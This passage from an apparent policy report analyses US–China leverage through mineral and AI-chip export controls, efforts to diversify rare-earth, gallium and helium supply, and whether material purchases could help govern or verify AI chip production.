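Mineral leverage has therefore made chip controls harder for the United States to impose, but it has not limited how strict they can be. It has worked best against new measures that hit many companies at once, during a shortage that was closing factories. Its effect is also hard to separate from Trump's own willingness to sell chips, since his administration could call H20 sales a concession even if it would have allowed them anyway.

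### Camba's case that chip controls will last longer

In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that China's rare-earth leverage is used up as China exercises it, while American control over chips renews itself. He compares the two on durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability, and judges the American position stronger on all five.

On how long China's advantage will last, Camba argues that high prices and government money lead to new refineries, as they did after China restricted supplies in 2010. China's falling share of rare-earth refining supports this argument. But Japan has spent more than fifteen years diversifying and still ran short of dysprosium and yttrium in 2026. Camba expects new projects to weaken China's advantage only by the early 2030s, if they reach their planned capacity, whereas both sides renew their truce for two months at a time.

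Western countries have plenty of ore and access to the basic refining methods, but he also concedes that replacing China's supply of heavy rare earths, which give it most of its leverage, will take longer. He cites figures that put the US and allied share of the world's chipmaking equipment production at about 90%, which is why China can build data centres more easily than it can fill them with advanced processors.

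Camba's argument about precision is the weakest. He says a rare-earth ban raises prices in China and so hurts Chinese manufacturers. His evidence is a 40% rise in the price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025, but neodymium and praseodymium oxides did not need an export licence. An export restriction should keep more material at home and lower the domestic price, as happened with the controlled materials. In 2026 dysprosium, gallium and yttrium oxide all cost far more in Europe than in China.

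China has also targeted its licences precisely. It cut yttrium oxide shipments to Japan almost to nothing while sending more to other countries. Camba (2025) had argued in *Today’s Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* that China regulates supply instead of imposing an embargo, which lets it shape how foreign companies adapt.

By feedback, Camba means that each use of a lever changes its future strength. China's controls pushed Washington to fund mines and refineries, while Chinese purchases of American chips help to pay for the next, better generation. He puts American supercomputing power for AI training at about five times China's, and cites Epoch AI's estimate that the performance of leading US systems doubles every nine months. If Chinese capacity doubles every d months, the gap after t months is:

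Gap = 5 × 2^(t/9 − t/d)

The gap would grow from five times to eighty times in three years if China's capacity stood still, but only to ten times if that capacity doubled every twelve months. How much the leverage from chip controls renews over time therefore depends on how fast China can make, buy, rent or smuggle chips. Part of Camba's feedback loop has also stopped, because Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

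His last point is sustainability, or how long each side can bear the strain. He cites pollution and rising expenses in Chinese refining, and the money available to American technology companies. But American leverage also needs political support. The US government approved 880,000 advanced chips for China without any public mineral concession in return. Farrell thinks China is better placed to plan its use of coercion because the Trump administration has cut more than half the staff of the National Security Council, though he expects China to make mistakes too.

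The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* accepts Camba's view of rare earths but applies the same reasoning to chips. American controls pushed Chinese companies to develop their own products, just as Chinese controls push carmakers towards motors without rare earths. On this view, both countries' controls lose leverage as they are used, and what matters is which country's leverage weakens faster.

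### The two levers compared

| | Chinese control of minerals | American control of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for car factories; months or more for fabs | Slow at first, because installed chips keep working |
| Substitutes | Stocks, resale and redesign; new heavy rare-earth refineries take years | Chinese chips, rental and smuggling; advanced tools are very hard to replace |
| Cost to the country using it | Small export sales, but some loss of future customers | Large sales for Nvidia and toolmakers |
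| Decay with use | Gradual as others build refineries | Gradual as China builds its own industry, offset by better American chips |

Mineral restrictions take effect faster than chip controls, which makes them more useful in a negotiation. A carmaker without magnets has to stop its production line, while a Chinese AI company without new processors can keep using its old ones, though it falls further behind as competitors upgrade. Camba reports that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent have postponed major training runs.

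China also gives up less money by restricting rare earths than the US does by restricting chips. The rare-earth market is worth about $6.4 billion a year. At a conservative guess of $20,000 each, the 880,000 approved chips would bring in $17.6 billion. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, even after it stopped selling the H200. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

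Over five or ten years the American position looks stronger, mainly because of the chipmaking tools. A country can build a rare-earth refinery with money, chemists and time, but to build an EUV machine it would have to reproduce the work of ASML and its many specialised suppliers. Camba is therefore probably right about which side's leverage will last longer, though either side could have more leverage in January 2027.

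Which years matter most also depends on how fast AI advances. Farrell suggests that the Biden administration bet on reaching self-improving AI first, so chip controls would only have to work until then. In August 2025 he thought that bet was failing. AI has advanced much faster since then, which makes the next few years look more important and mineral leverage that lasts until the early 2030s harder to dismiss.

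### Deterrence, or two separate issues?

Each country can now hurt the other, and that may discourage both from using their broadest controls. Farrell describes this as "a much more delicate stage of mutual interdependence". The affiliates rule and the October package have both stayed suspended for over a year since Busan, which partly supports his view.

Deterrence has not prevented smaller measures. In August 2026 China answered American restrictions with tighter controls on drones, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and action against six US entities, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). China did not add new mineral controls. Both sides seem to retaliate without breaking the main bargain, but neither has published its limits, so either side could cross one by mistake.

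Others think Washington should not trade chip controls for minerals at all. They argue that if the controls exist to keep advanced AI from China's military, a need for magnets is no reason to relax them. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over the controls when Xi visited in September 2026. Refusing to trade would protect the controls from short-term bargaining, but it would also leave Washington with less to offer in a shortage, and it can't stop China from linking minerals to chip controls.

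Chinese officials present their rules as security measures. On 1 December 2026 the commerce ministry said that China's laws and regulations are defensive and do not target particular countries, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. That claim is hard to reconcile with China's export bans that name the United States and Japan. The ministry itself also links mineral and chip controls by treating American chip rules as a breach of the leaders' understanding.

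The US government has a similar problem. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called China's October 2025 rules "an exercise in economic coercion", and China's foreign ministry used almost the same phrase about the American data-centre rule. Both governments have genuine security concerns, but they have also suspended rules they had presented as security measures to get a better trade deal.

### The position in early December 2026

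Bessent announced on 24 September that the truce would run for two more months, to 10 January 2027. The affiliates rule will come back after that date unless the Commerce Department acts, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), and so will China's October package unless Beijing acts. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

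| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | Truce, affiliates-rule suspension and October-package suspension end |
| 27 January 2027 | Suspension of China's gallium and germanium ban ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Overseas data centres reach the 90-day deadline for licences |

Relations have worsened since Shenzhen. In late November Washington announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned it could double them if talks collapse. The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports that on 30 November Washington told American companies that China's business environment had deteriorated and that Beijing had previously "weaponised its control of rare earth supplies". Hours earlier China had imposed export controls on some advanced robots and their components.

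Congress may soon limit what Trump can offer. By 3 December House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, Eastland reports:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, and of others as powerful, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban. It also covers remote access, which could put the data-centre rule on firmer legal ground.
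- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict more chipmaking tools. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply the controls to foreign companies directly. ASML and others would need permission to service restricted machines in China.

Beijing denounced the plan to attach the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trump can suspend a Commerce Department rule in exchange for magnets, as he did at Busan, but he would need Congress to repeal a law. If the bills pass, he will have less to offer in January, and China will have less reason to expect that withholding minerals can get the new chip controls lifted.

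## Ways to reduce the dependence, and how long they take

The Trump administration has committed over $7.3 billion to rare-earth projects since early 2025, according to CSIS. That is more than the world's rare-earth market is worth in a year. Most of the money is going to projects that will take years to produce any metal. Stockpiles can help much sooner, but only until they run out.

### Why companies didn't diversify on their own

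A refinery outside China has to survive periods of low prices, which Beijing can cause by raising its mining quota. Suppose a new refinery can make neodymium-praseodymium oxide for $80 a kilogram. It earns $20 a kilogram if the market price is $100 and loses $20 if the price falls to $60. An investor who thinks both prices are equally likely expects to earn nothing, so the refinery doesn't get built, even if Beijing never raises the quota.

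Buyers could remove this risk by promising a higher price under a long contract. The extra cost would be trivial for a chipmaker, but chipmakers rarely buy these metals themselves. A coating company buys yttrium oxide and sells coated parts to a toolmaker or a fab. It competes on price and bears only a small part of the loss if the fab has to stop. Each buyer would also rather let a competitor pay to keep a second supplier in business.

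General Motors was an exception. It signed supply contracts with magnet makers in the United States in 2023 and 2025, but China's April 2025 controls reportedly still affected it, according to Sanderson.

Gallium and germanium pose a further problem because they are by-products. At Chinese prices, the world's entire 2025 gallium output would be worth about $260 million, which is too little to matter much to companies that sell alumina by the million tonnes.

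### Price floors and guaranteed purchases

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. When the market price is lower, the government pays roughly this amount:

Payment = ($110 − market price per kg) × kilograms sold

MP Materials (2026) recorded $17.6 million under the agreement in the second quarter of 2026, on sales of 1,006 tonnes, and $8.1 million in the third quarter, on sales of 1,020 tonnes. The subsidy fell from about $17 a kilogram to $8 as the market price rose. The table shows what the floor would cost at other prices if the company sold 4,000 tonnes a year, close to its current rate.

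| Market price per kg | Subsidy per kg | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $60 | $240 million |
| $69 (average in 2025) | $41 | $164 million |
| $102 (implied for the third quarter of 2026) | $8 | $32 million |
| $110 or more | None | None |

The guarantee uses prices from Asian Metal, a pricing company based in Beijing. China's quotas therefore affect the American government's bill, which rises by about $40 million a year for every $10 fall in the price. But China can no longer bankrupt MP Materials by making neodymium cheap, so it has less reason to try. Low prices still threaten producers without a price floor.

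The Pentagon also promised to buy all the magnets from the company's planned 10X factory in Texas for ten years. Together, the price floor and the purchase guarantee protect the company against both low prices and a lack of customers. They seem to have reassured lenders, since JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs then provided $1 billion in private financing.

MP Materials' neodymium-praseodymium output rose 41% year on year to a record 1,018 tonnes in the third quarter. Magnet production is taking longer, according to finanzen.at's *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (2026). The company's first magnet plant has only now qualified to supply General Motors, and its 10X magnet plant should begin commissioning in late 2028.

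The floor covers metals that China exports without a licence. It does not directly help with dysprosium, terbium or yttrium, which matter more to chipmakers' suppliers, but it does support a company that plans to separate dysprosium and terbium.

Lynas has a similar guarantee from Japan. In March 2026 it agreed to supply 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year, more than two-thirds of its output in the year to June, at no less than $110 a kilogram. The US government has also committed to buying Lynas's oxides at a floor price of $110.

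High prices alone do not quickly increase the supply of metal. Record prices raised Lynas's revenue by 55% in the September quarter of 2026, but its sales volume fell by 17.7%, according to International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026).

### Stockpiles

A stockpile is far cheaper to fill before a shortage than during one. At November's prices, 1,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide would cost about $9 million in China and $1.15 billion in Europe, assuming that much were available there. A thousand tonnes is about ten months of China's total exports at this year's rate.

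Gallium is cheap to stockpile even at crisis prices. A year's US consumption would cost about $48 million at $2,500 a kilogram, and borrowing that sum at 6% would cost $2.9 million a year. Nassar and colleagues estimated that losing China's gallium for a year would cost the US economy $3.1 billion. If the stockpile prevented all of that loss, it would be worth holding if the chance of a cutoff exceeded about 0.1% a year.

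Other materials are harder to store:

- **Metals and oxides** keep for years in sealed containers, so gallium, germanium and yttrium oxide suit a stockpile well.
- **Magnets** come in many shapes, and a stock of the wrong ones is of little use. A stock of dysprosium metal helps only if someone nearby can make magnets from it.
- **Neon** keeps indefinitely in cylinders but takes up a lot of space.
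- **Hydrogen fluoride and hydrogen bromide** are toxic and corrosive, which limits how much a site can hold.
- **Helium** needs a salt cavern if the stock is large.

The largest new American stockpile is Project Vault, which President Trump announced in February 2026. It combines a loan of up to $10 billion from the US Export-Import Bank with nearly $2 billion of private money. In June the bank was preparing to close the first part of the funding, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Congress has separately provided $2 billion for the older National Defense Stockpile.

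Japan has had a government-backed stockpiling system for much longer, with stocks meant to cover months of disruption. In 2023, South Korea set a target of 100 days' supply of critical minerals. Those stocks would outlast a licensing delay, but not Japan's current shortage of heavy rare earths, which has lasted about a year.

A government that buys during a shortage takes material away from the companies it wants to protect. Project Vault should therefore buy gallium and yttrium slowly for now, and buy faster whenever Chinese licences become easier to get.

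### New refineries for heavy rare earths

Lynas Rare Earths is the only company outside China that has reported steady commercial output of separated dysprosium and terbium. Its *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives output of 9, 26, 8 and 19 tonnes in successive quarters, or 62 tonnes for the year. That is just over a third of what China shipped to Japan alone in 2024.

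| Company | Separated heavy rare earths so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas (Malaysia) | 62 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in a year; first samarium in March 2026 | Gadolinium in the second half of 2027; yttrium in early 2028 |
| MP Materials (California) | No dysprosium or terbium in its third-quarter production figures | Plant designed for 200 tonnes a year of the two metals |
| Energy Fuels (Utah) | Pilot amounts, such as 25 kilograms of gadolinium oxide | Commercial equipment for dysprosium and terbium by early 2028 |
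| Iluka (Australia) | None from its own refinery, which is 65% built | Finish the refinery |
| Serra Verde (Brazil) | None; it sells a mixed concentrate | Decide whether to build a separation plant |

Schedules have already slipped. In *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification*, Thakare and Verma reported that Energy Fuels was aiming for commercial-scale dysprosium production by 2026, but the company now expects to finish installing the equipment in early 2028. MP Materials said in November 2025 that it would begin commissioning its heavy rare-earth plant in mid-2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it sold $31.6 million of mixed rare earths from inventory without separating them.

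Lynas's difficulties show why these projects are slow even for an experienced company. The estimated cost of its heavy rare-earth expansion has risen from A$180 million to A$294 million. Lynas blames stricter customer requirements, the higher price of equipment made outside China, and general cost increases. Variable ore and trouble with a new water-recycling plant also disrupted production in the June quarter.

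Iluka has started making dysprosium and terbium metal on a commercial scale, according to International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026). Its refinery isn't finished, so the oxide it used presumably came from another producer, and this doesn't yet add to the supply of separated heavy rare earths. It does help with the next step, turning the oxides into metal, which few companies outside China can do.

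Yttrium is further behind. Serra Verde's Brazilian deposit could become a large source, since yttrium should make up 42% of its full output. But a US-backed buyer has agreed to take only the mine's four magnet metals, which don't include yttrium. An offer to buy the yttrium as well, at a guaranteed price, would help chipmaking more than another price floor for neodymium.

Some start-ups hope to avoid solvent extraction by using methods such as chromatography, which passes dissolved rare earths through a column of resin that holds some elements longer than others. Chromatography makes very pure products, but CSIS considers it too slow and expensive for large volumes. It might still be profitable for small amounts of high-purity yttrium at today's European prices, though those prices could collapse if China issued more licences.

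### Gallium, germanium and helium

Of the materials with concentrated supply, gallium is probably the easiest to source outside China, because alumina refineries elsewhere already process the ore and only need to add recovery circuits. In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to back a plant in Western Australia that could produce 100 tonnes a year. The Greek company Metlen plans to recover another 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Together these would almost match China's net exports of 159 tonnes in 2022, though demand has grown since then.

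Korea Zinc plans to begin producing germanium at its South Korean smelter in 2028. Because some zinc smelters are struggling, governments that want more germanium may have to support the zinc business too.

Chipmakers need new helium sources that don't depend on the Strait of Hormuz, such as the planned plant in Oman and the start-up Pulsar's deposit in Minnesota. Both are years from supplying fabs. Storing more helium would help sooner. A year's supply for the world's chipmakers would cost about $480 million at the 2025 base price, and existing caverns have room for it.

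A reserve would also need spare containers, which distributors have little reason to buy. Replacing the 200 or so that were stuck in the Middle East would cost about $200 million, a small sum for the chip industry. Recycling inside fabs would make any reserve last longer.

### Using less, and recycling

Magnet makers can use less dysprosium by putting it only near the surfaces of a magnet's crystal grains, where it is needed most. Chinese companies are also cutting their use of heavy rare earths, partly because supplies from Myanmar are unreliable. Sanderson warns that these reductions will take time and that there may be a physical limit to how far some uses can be cut.

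Recycled magnets are an attractive source of rare earths because they contain far more dysprosium than most ores and leave no thorium to dispose of. In September 2026 Cyclic Materials opened the largest rare-earth recycling plant in the United States (Arnoldi, 2026, *Cyclic Materials starts commercial operation of rare earths recovery facility in Arizona*). The plant can process 25,000 tonnes of old components a year.

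Most of that weight is steel, copper and other materials. If magnets made up 5% of it and rare earths were 30% of each magnet, the plant could recover at most 375 tonnes of rare earths a year, mainly neodymium. The number of magnets people throw away also limits recycling. Magnets in cars and wind turbines last for a decade or more, so those scrapped today date from when the world made far fewer.

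### Japan since 2010

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when China cut supplies after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships. Within months the Japanese government set aside ¥100 billion, then about $1.2 billion, for substitutes, recycling and foreign mines.

Japan's state minerals agency, JOGMEC, invested in several foreign projects. The investments Sanderson lists total about $525 million, nearly half of it for Lynas in 2011. That money helped Lynas survive the low prices that followed. Without Japan's support, there might have been no large rare-earth producer outside China in 2025.

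China supplied about 90% of Japan's rare earths at the time of the dispute, and the Center on Global Energy Policy puts Japan's reliance at about 70% today. So fifteen years of effort reduced dependence by about 20 percentage points. That 70% includes the metals hardest to replace, and Japan ran short of dysprosium and yttrium soon after China tightened its controls in 2026.

This is partly because Japan focused on light rare earths, the easier part of the problem, for most of the period. JOGMEC's 2011 investment in Lynas was for light rare earths. JOGMEC put $12 million into a heavy rare-earth project in Namibia in 2020, but made its first large investment in heavy rare earths only in 2023, when it put A$200 million into Lynas. Lynas produced its first dysprosium two years later.

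Japan's slow progress may be a poor guide to what the United States and its allies can do now. Japan acted mostly alone, and prices were low for much of the 2010s. Today several governments are funding the effort at the same time, and heavy rare earths sell for far more outside China than inside it.

### Agreements between allies

No ally has the whole supply chain. Australia has ore, Malaysia has Lynas's refinery, Japan has magnet makers, and the United States has money and a large market. The United States signed minerals agreements with the other three countries in 2025, and Malaysia promised not to impose bans or quotas on rare-earth exports to the United States. Saudi Arabia agreed to work with the Pentagon and MP Materials on a new refinery.

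In February 2026 the United States and Japan agreed to work towards price floors backed by charges at the border. An importer that buys a metal below the agreed minimum would pay the difference to the government, so manufacturers rather than taxpayers would bear the cost of secure supply. But a magnet maker in a country without the floor could still buy cheap Chinese metal and undercut competitors in member countries, so the system needs many members.

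Allies also compete for the same material. Lynas has agreed to sell Japan up to 75% of its heavy rare-earth oxides. At last year's output of dysprosium and terbium, the deal would leave as little as 16 tonnes for everyone else, including the Pentagon. This may be good for AI chip production, because Japan makes many of the tools, coatings and parts that fabs need.

Many of the announcements are weaker than they sound. The Export-Import Bank has issued letters of intent worth nearly $4 billion for rare-earth projects, but these are not loans. The Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) has a $20 billion minerals initiative, but analysts cited in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Says US Will Catch China On Rare Earth Mineral Production* (2026) warn that American tariffs on the other three members could undermine it.

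### Ten months or ten years?

*Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China's Within 10 Months* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in Manila on 17 November 2026, "We're gonna catch them within 10 months, they say". *The US will catch up with China in rare earth elements* (Fakti.bg) notes that he gave no volumes and did not say whether he was counting production in other countries.

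Trump's claim that US rare-earth output will match China's within 10 months is not credible if he meant mining. China mined 270,000 tonnes in 2025 and the United States about 50,000, according to US Geological Survey figures reported in 观察者网's *特朗普声称：美稀土产量将在10个月内追平中国* (2026). American output grew by 12% that year, and at that rate it would take about 15 years to reach China's 2025 level. In the third quarter of 2026, output of rare-earth concentrate at Mountain Pass was 3% lower than a year earlier.

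Trump also said that the United States would have everything it needs within ten months, which is an easier goal. In 2025 the country produced 8,900 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals, about a third of what it used. It could get much closer to meeting its needs for neodymium by September 2027, especially with Australian help. But Lynas and Energy Fuels will not have their new heavy rare-earth lines ready by then, and no American company is due to produce yttrium in quantity.

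Independent forecasts give much longer timelines. Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute, a think tank in Toronto, doubts the United States could match China's capabilities even in a decade. Thakare and Verma think the United States and its partners could meet a significant share of American magnet needs by 2028 if planned projects succeed, but that full independence in heavy rare earths is unlikely in the near term. These forecasts can both be right because a country can secure enough supply for its most important factories long before it matches China's whole industry.

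Pentagon suppliers must stop using Chinese rare-earth magnets by 1 January 2027. CSIS warned in spring 2026 that they might not be able to comply without much more new capacity.

### Cost, pollution and subsidy races

Critics of these policies object to paying more for metal that China sells for less. The objection is strong for lanthanum and cerium, which are in surplus, but weak for materials where a shortage of a few million dollars' worth can disrupt a much larger industry. Costs rise quickly when governments try to rebuild whole industries, as the United States is doing with magnets.

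New mines and refineries also bring pollution. USA Rare Earth plans to pour large amounts of acid over low-grade ore at its Round Top deposit in Texas, and mining Malaysia's clay deposits could cause the same kind of damage as in Myanmar. Supporters of new projects reply that buying from China only moves the harm elsewhere, often to places with weaker rules. Lynas says its Malaysian plant passed a government environmental audit in 2026 with no violations, so cleaner production is possible. But it costs more, and a price floor that ignores pollution would guarantee clean and dirty producers the same minimum price.

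The risk of a subsidy race is most obvious in magnets. Companies have announced or started building up to 50,000 tonnes of annual magnet capacity in the United States, which could be available by 2030. The country has been importing about 6,800 tonnes a year from China, not counting magnets inside finished goods. MP Materials plans on 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium for 10,000 tonnes of magnets. At the same ratio, 50,000 tonnes of magnets would need 1,000 tonnes of the two elements, 16 times what Lynas produced last year.

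Some spare capacity is useful because it gives buyers an alternative supplier. But a magnet factory with no other source of dysprosium still depends on China for its most heat-resistant products. Governments would get more security for their money by spending less on magnet plants and more on heavy rare-earth separation, where private investors face the greatest risk.

The table below gives rough estimates of how long it would take, counting from December 2026, to supply chipmakers and their toolmakers without the current dominant source. Replacing that source for every industry would take longer.

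| Material | Quickest relief | Lasting remedy | Realistic years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | Buy from Lynas and MP Materials | More magnet plants outside China | 1–3 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Stocks; magnets that use less | Separation plants in Malaysia, the United States and Australia | 3–7 |
| Yttrium | Stocks of oxide and coated parts | Separation in Malaysia, then Brazil | 2–5 |
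| Gallium | Stocks and recycled scrap | Recovery at alumina refineries | 2–4 |
| Germanium | Recycled scrap; other lens materials | Recovery at zinc smelters | 2–5 |
| Helium | US exports, caverns and recycling | New plants outside the Gulf; spare containers | 3–6 |
| Neon | Recycling; less frequent gas changes | Purification at large oxygen plants | 1–3 |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Stocks; other qualified plants | New gas plants and tungsten refining outside China | 2–4 |

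## What material chokepoints mean for governing AI through its hardware

Most proposals for governing AI through its hardware deal with finished chips and the data centres that hold them. Materials matter to these proposals because chipmakers can't work without them, and because China, one of the two leading AI powers, controls the supply of several.

### Why chips looked easier to govern than software

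Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm, but nobody can copy a chip without a fab. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built the best-known case for compute governance on this difference. They gave four properties that make computing power a good point of control:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
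- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and a law can set limits in numbers. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using EUV machines that only ASML makes.

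Rules on AI chips can also leave most computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip.

Later work has cast more doubt on the first three properties than on the fourth. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need about 3,700 in three years at the low rate and a single chip at the high rate.

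Sastry and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that the most capable models will still need the most computing power, so regulators can keep watching the few companies that build them. That works if the danger comes mainly from the leading developers, but if a fixed level of ability is dangerous in itself, watching only those companies doesn't work because more people can reach that level every year.

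Developers can also improve a model after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model below the 10²⁵ threshold can match leading ones if its users use enough computing power to run it, for instance by having it try a problem many times. Training may also become harder to spot. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues called massively decentralised training technically infeasible, but Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

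Many existing chips are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It found the buildings for only 15% of them, though it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden data centres to fail first as dangerous models need fewer chips. Tracking new chips should work for longer because so few factories make them.

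Compute governance increasingly relies on the chip supply chain being concentrated. Ansari estimates that this concentration will last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Some tools a treaty would need, such as tamper-resistant counters inside chips, could take six to eight years to develop and deploy widely.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) offers a less flattering reason for the focus on chips: they suit existing export controls. Officials can inspect a chip and license its shipment. They can do the same with a drum of yttrium oxide, so materials might seem to offer a similar means of control.

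### Could materials work as the same kind of lever?

The table applies the four properties to two specialised products, EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and to three materials. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Yes; very large, and ASML installs them | Yes; they also need ASML's parts and service | Yes; easy to count | One maker |
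| HBM | Partly; small, but most of it goes into accelerators | Yes, at the factory | Yes; each accelerator model has a fixed number of stacks | Three makers |
| Rare earths | Poorly | Partly; traders can resell them | By weight, which says little about chips | China refined about 90% in 2024 and 85% in 2025 |
| Helium | Poorly, once it leaves the plant | Partly; distributors can ration it | By volume, but recycling hides how much a fab uses | United States and Qatar, 76% before the war |
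| Neon | Poorly | Weakly; many large oxygen plants could capture it | By volume, with the same problem | China probably leads |

EUV machines and HBM are good control points for governing AI because they have few uses besides making advanced chips. Most of the supply of each material goes to buyers who don't make advanced chips, so materials are poor control points even when one country dominates the supply.

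A helium cutoff would be a blunt way to restrict AI chips, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the world makes 10 million accelerators a year, each with two large processor chips and eight stacks of HBM, with twelve memory chips per stack. A wafer holds about 60 of the processors or 500 of the memory chips, so the accelerators would take about 2.3 million wafers, or 4.5 million if half the chips were faulty. The higher figure is about 4% of the 108 million large wafers that fabs use each year. If each wafer took an average amount of helium, AI accelerators would account for less than 1% of the world's helium use. The real share is probably higher, since advanced chips go through more steps, but nearly all of any cut would still fall on other users.

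Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, which inspectors track from the mine to the enrichment plant. The comparison fits the chips better than the materials used to make them. Inspectors can weigh uranium at each stage because it ends up in the fuel or the bomb, but helium leaves the fab as exhaust and yttrium stays on the walls of the etching chamber, so an inspector could not trace either to a particular chip.

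The countries that control these materials also can't easily use them to restrict each other's AI chips. If Washington restricted helium exports, it would hurt the Taiwanese and South Korean fabs behind Nvidia's accelerators, while Chinese fabs could keep buying from Russia. Silicon wafers would be more practical to restrict, because every chip needs one and few companies make them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists them with EUV machines among the inputs that governments could restrict. But China has its own wafer makers, and fabs also need wafers to make chips for cars and phones.

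### Could purchases of materials expose secret chips?

Even if restricting a material's supply would be a poor way to control chip production, purchases of that material could provide evidence of how many chips a fab makes. If a country promised to limit its output of AI chips, inspectors could compare the number of chips a fab declared with the supplies it bought.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors might monitor chip fabs through their supply chains, though it does not recommend this as policy. Inspectors would check a declared fab's purchases for signs that it was making more chips than it reported or running undeclared machines, and suppliers' sales for signs of a secret fab. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, since it required Iran to get approval through the UN Security Council for many nuclear-related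 imports.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international register of controlled inputs that would include tungsten hexafluoride and other process gases, speciality photoresists, and the patterned plates used in EUV lithography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inventory audits in its plan for inspecting fabs. But the idea of tracking materials remains marginal. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including these two, and their list of policies for controlling new chips has no separate category for purchases of materials.

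The calculation an inspector would make is simple:

Wafers processed ≈ (gas bought − increase in stock) / gas used per wafer

A fab's gas use may be too variable to reveal secret production of AI chips. If a fab that processes 1.2 million wafers a year secretly made processors for 100,000 accelerators, enough for a very large training cluster, it would need about 6,700 extra wafers, or 0.6% of its output. This assumes two processors per accelerator and 60 per wafer, half of them faulty. Gas use per wafer can easily vary by more than 0.6% when engineers change a recipe or customers order a different chip.

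Helium would be an especially misleading signal. A fab that raised its recovery rate from 80% to 81% would need 5% less fresh helium, enough to hide about nine times as many wafers as the secret order required. Tungsten hexafluoride is a better signal because the fab can't reuse it, but the amount it uses still depends on the chip's design.

Inspectors would do better to count things that come in whole units. Every finished wafer starts as one blank wafer, although fabs also use some blanks for testing. The 100,000 accelerators in the example would need 800,000 stacks of HBM, and only three companies could supply that many. The 2023 paper also suggests putting instruments on the machines and monitoring what leaves the fab, which would measure output more directly than any purchase record.

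Orders for spare parts could reveal where an EUV machine is if someone has moved it to a secret site, because the machine would still need parts that only ASML and its suppliers make. A large order for chamber parts is weak evidence of extra production, however, because these parts wear out at different rates.

Purchase records would reveal the most if someone built a secret fab, because it would need dozens of gases and its suppliers would suddenly have a large new customer. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably remain true for some years. A Chinese fab could also buy many of its gases from Chinese companies, so a system like Iran's that covered only imports would miss those purchases. Material records could be a cheap extra check for inspectors who already had access to fabs and suppliers, but they couldn't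 replace that access.

### A way to resist chip controls

China can use its mineral leverage to push back against rules on chips. In June 2025, after China restricted rare earths, Bloomberg Law's *US Makes Export Controls Negotiable as Part of China Trade Talks* (2025) reported that American export curbs were "explicitly up for negotiation". In the Busan truce later that year, the United States and China directly traded suspensions of their controls.

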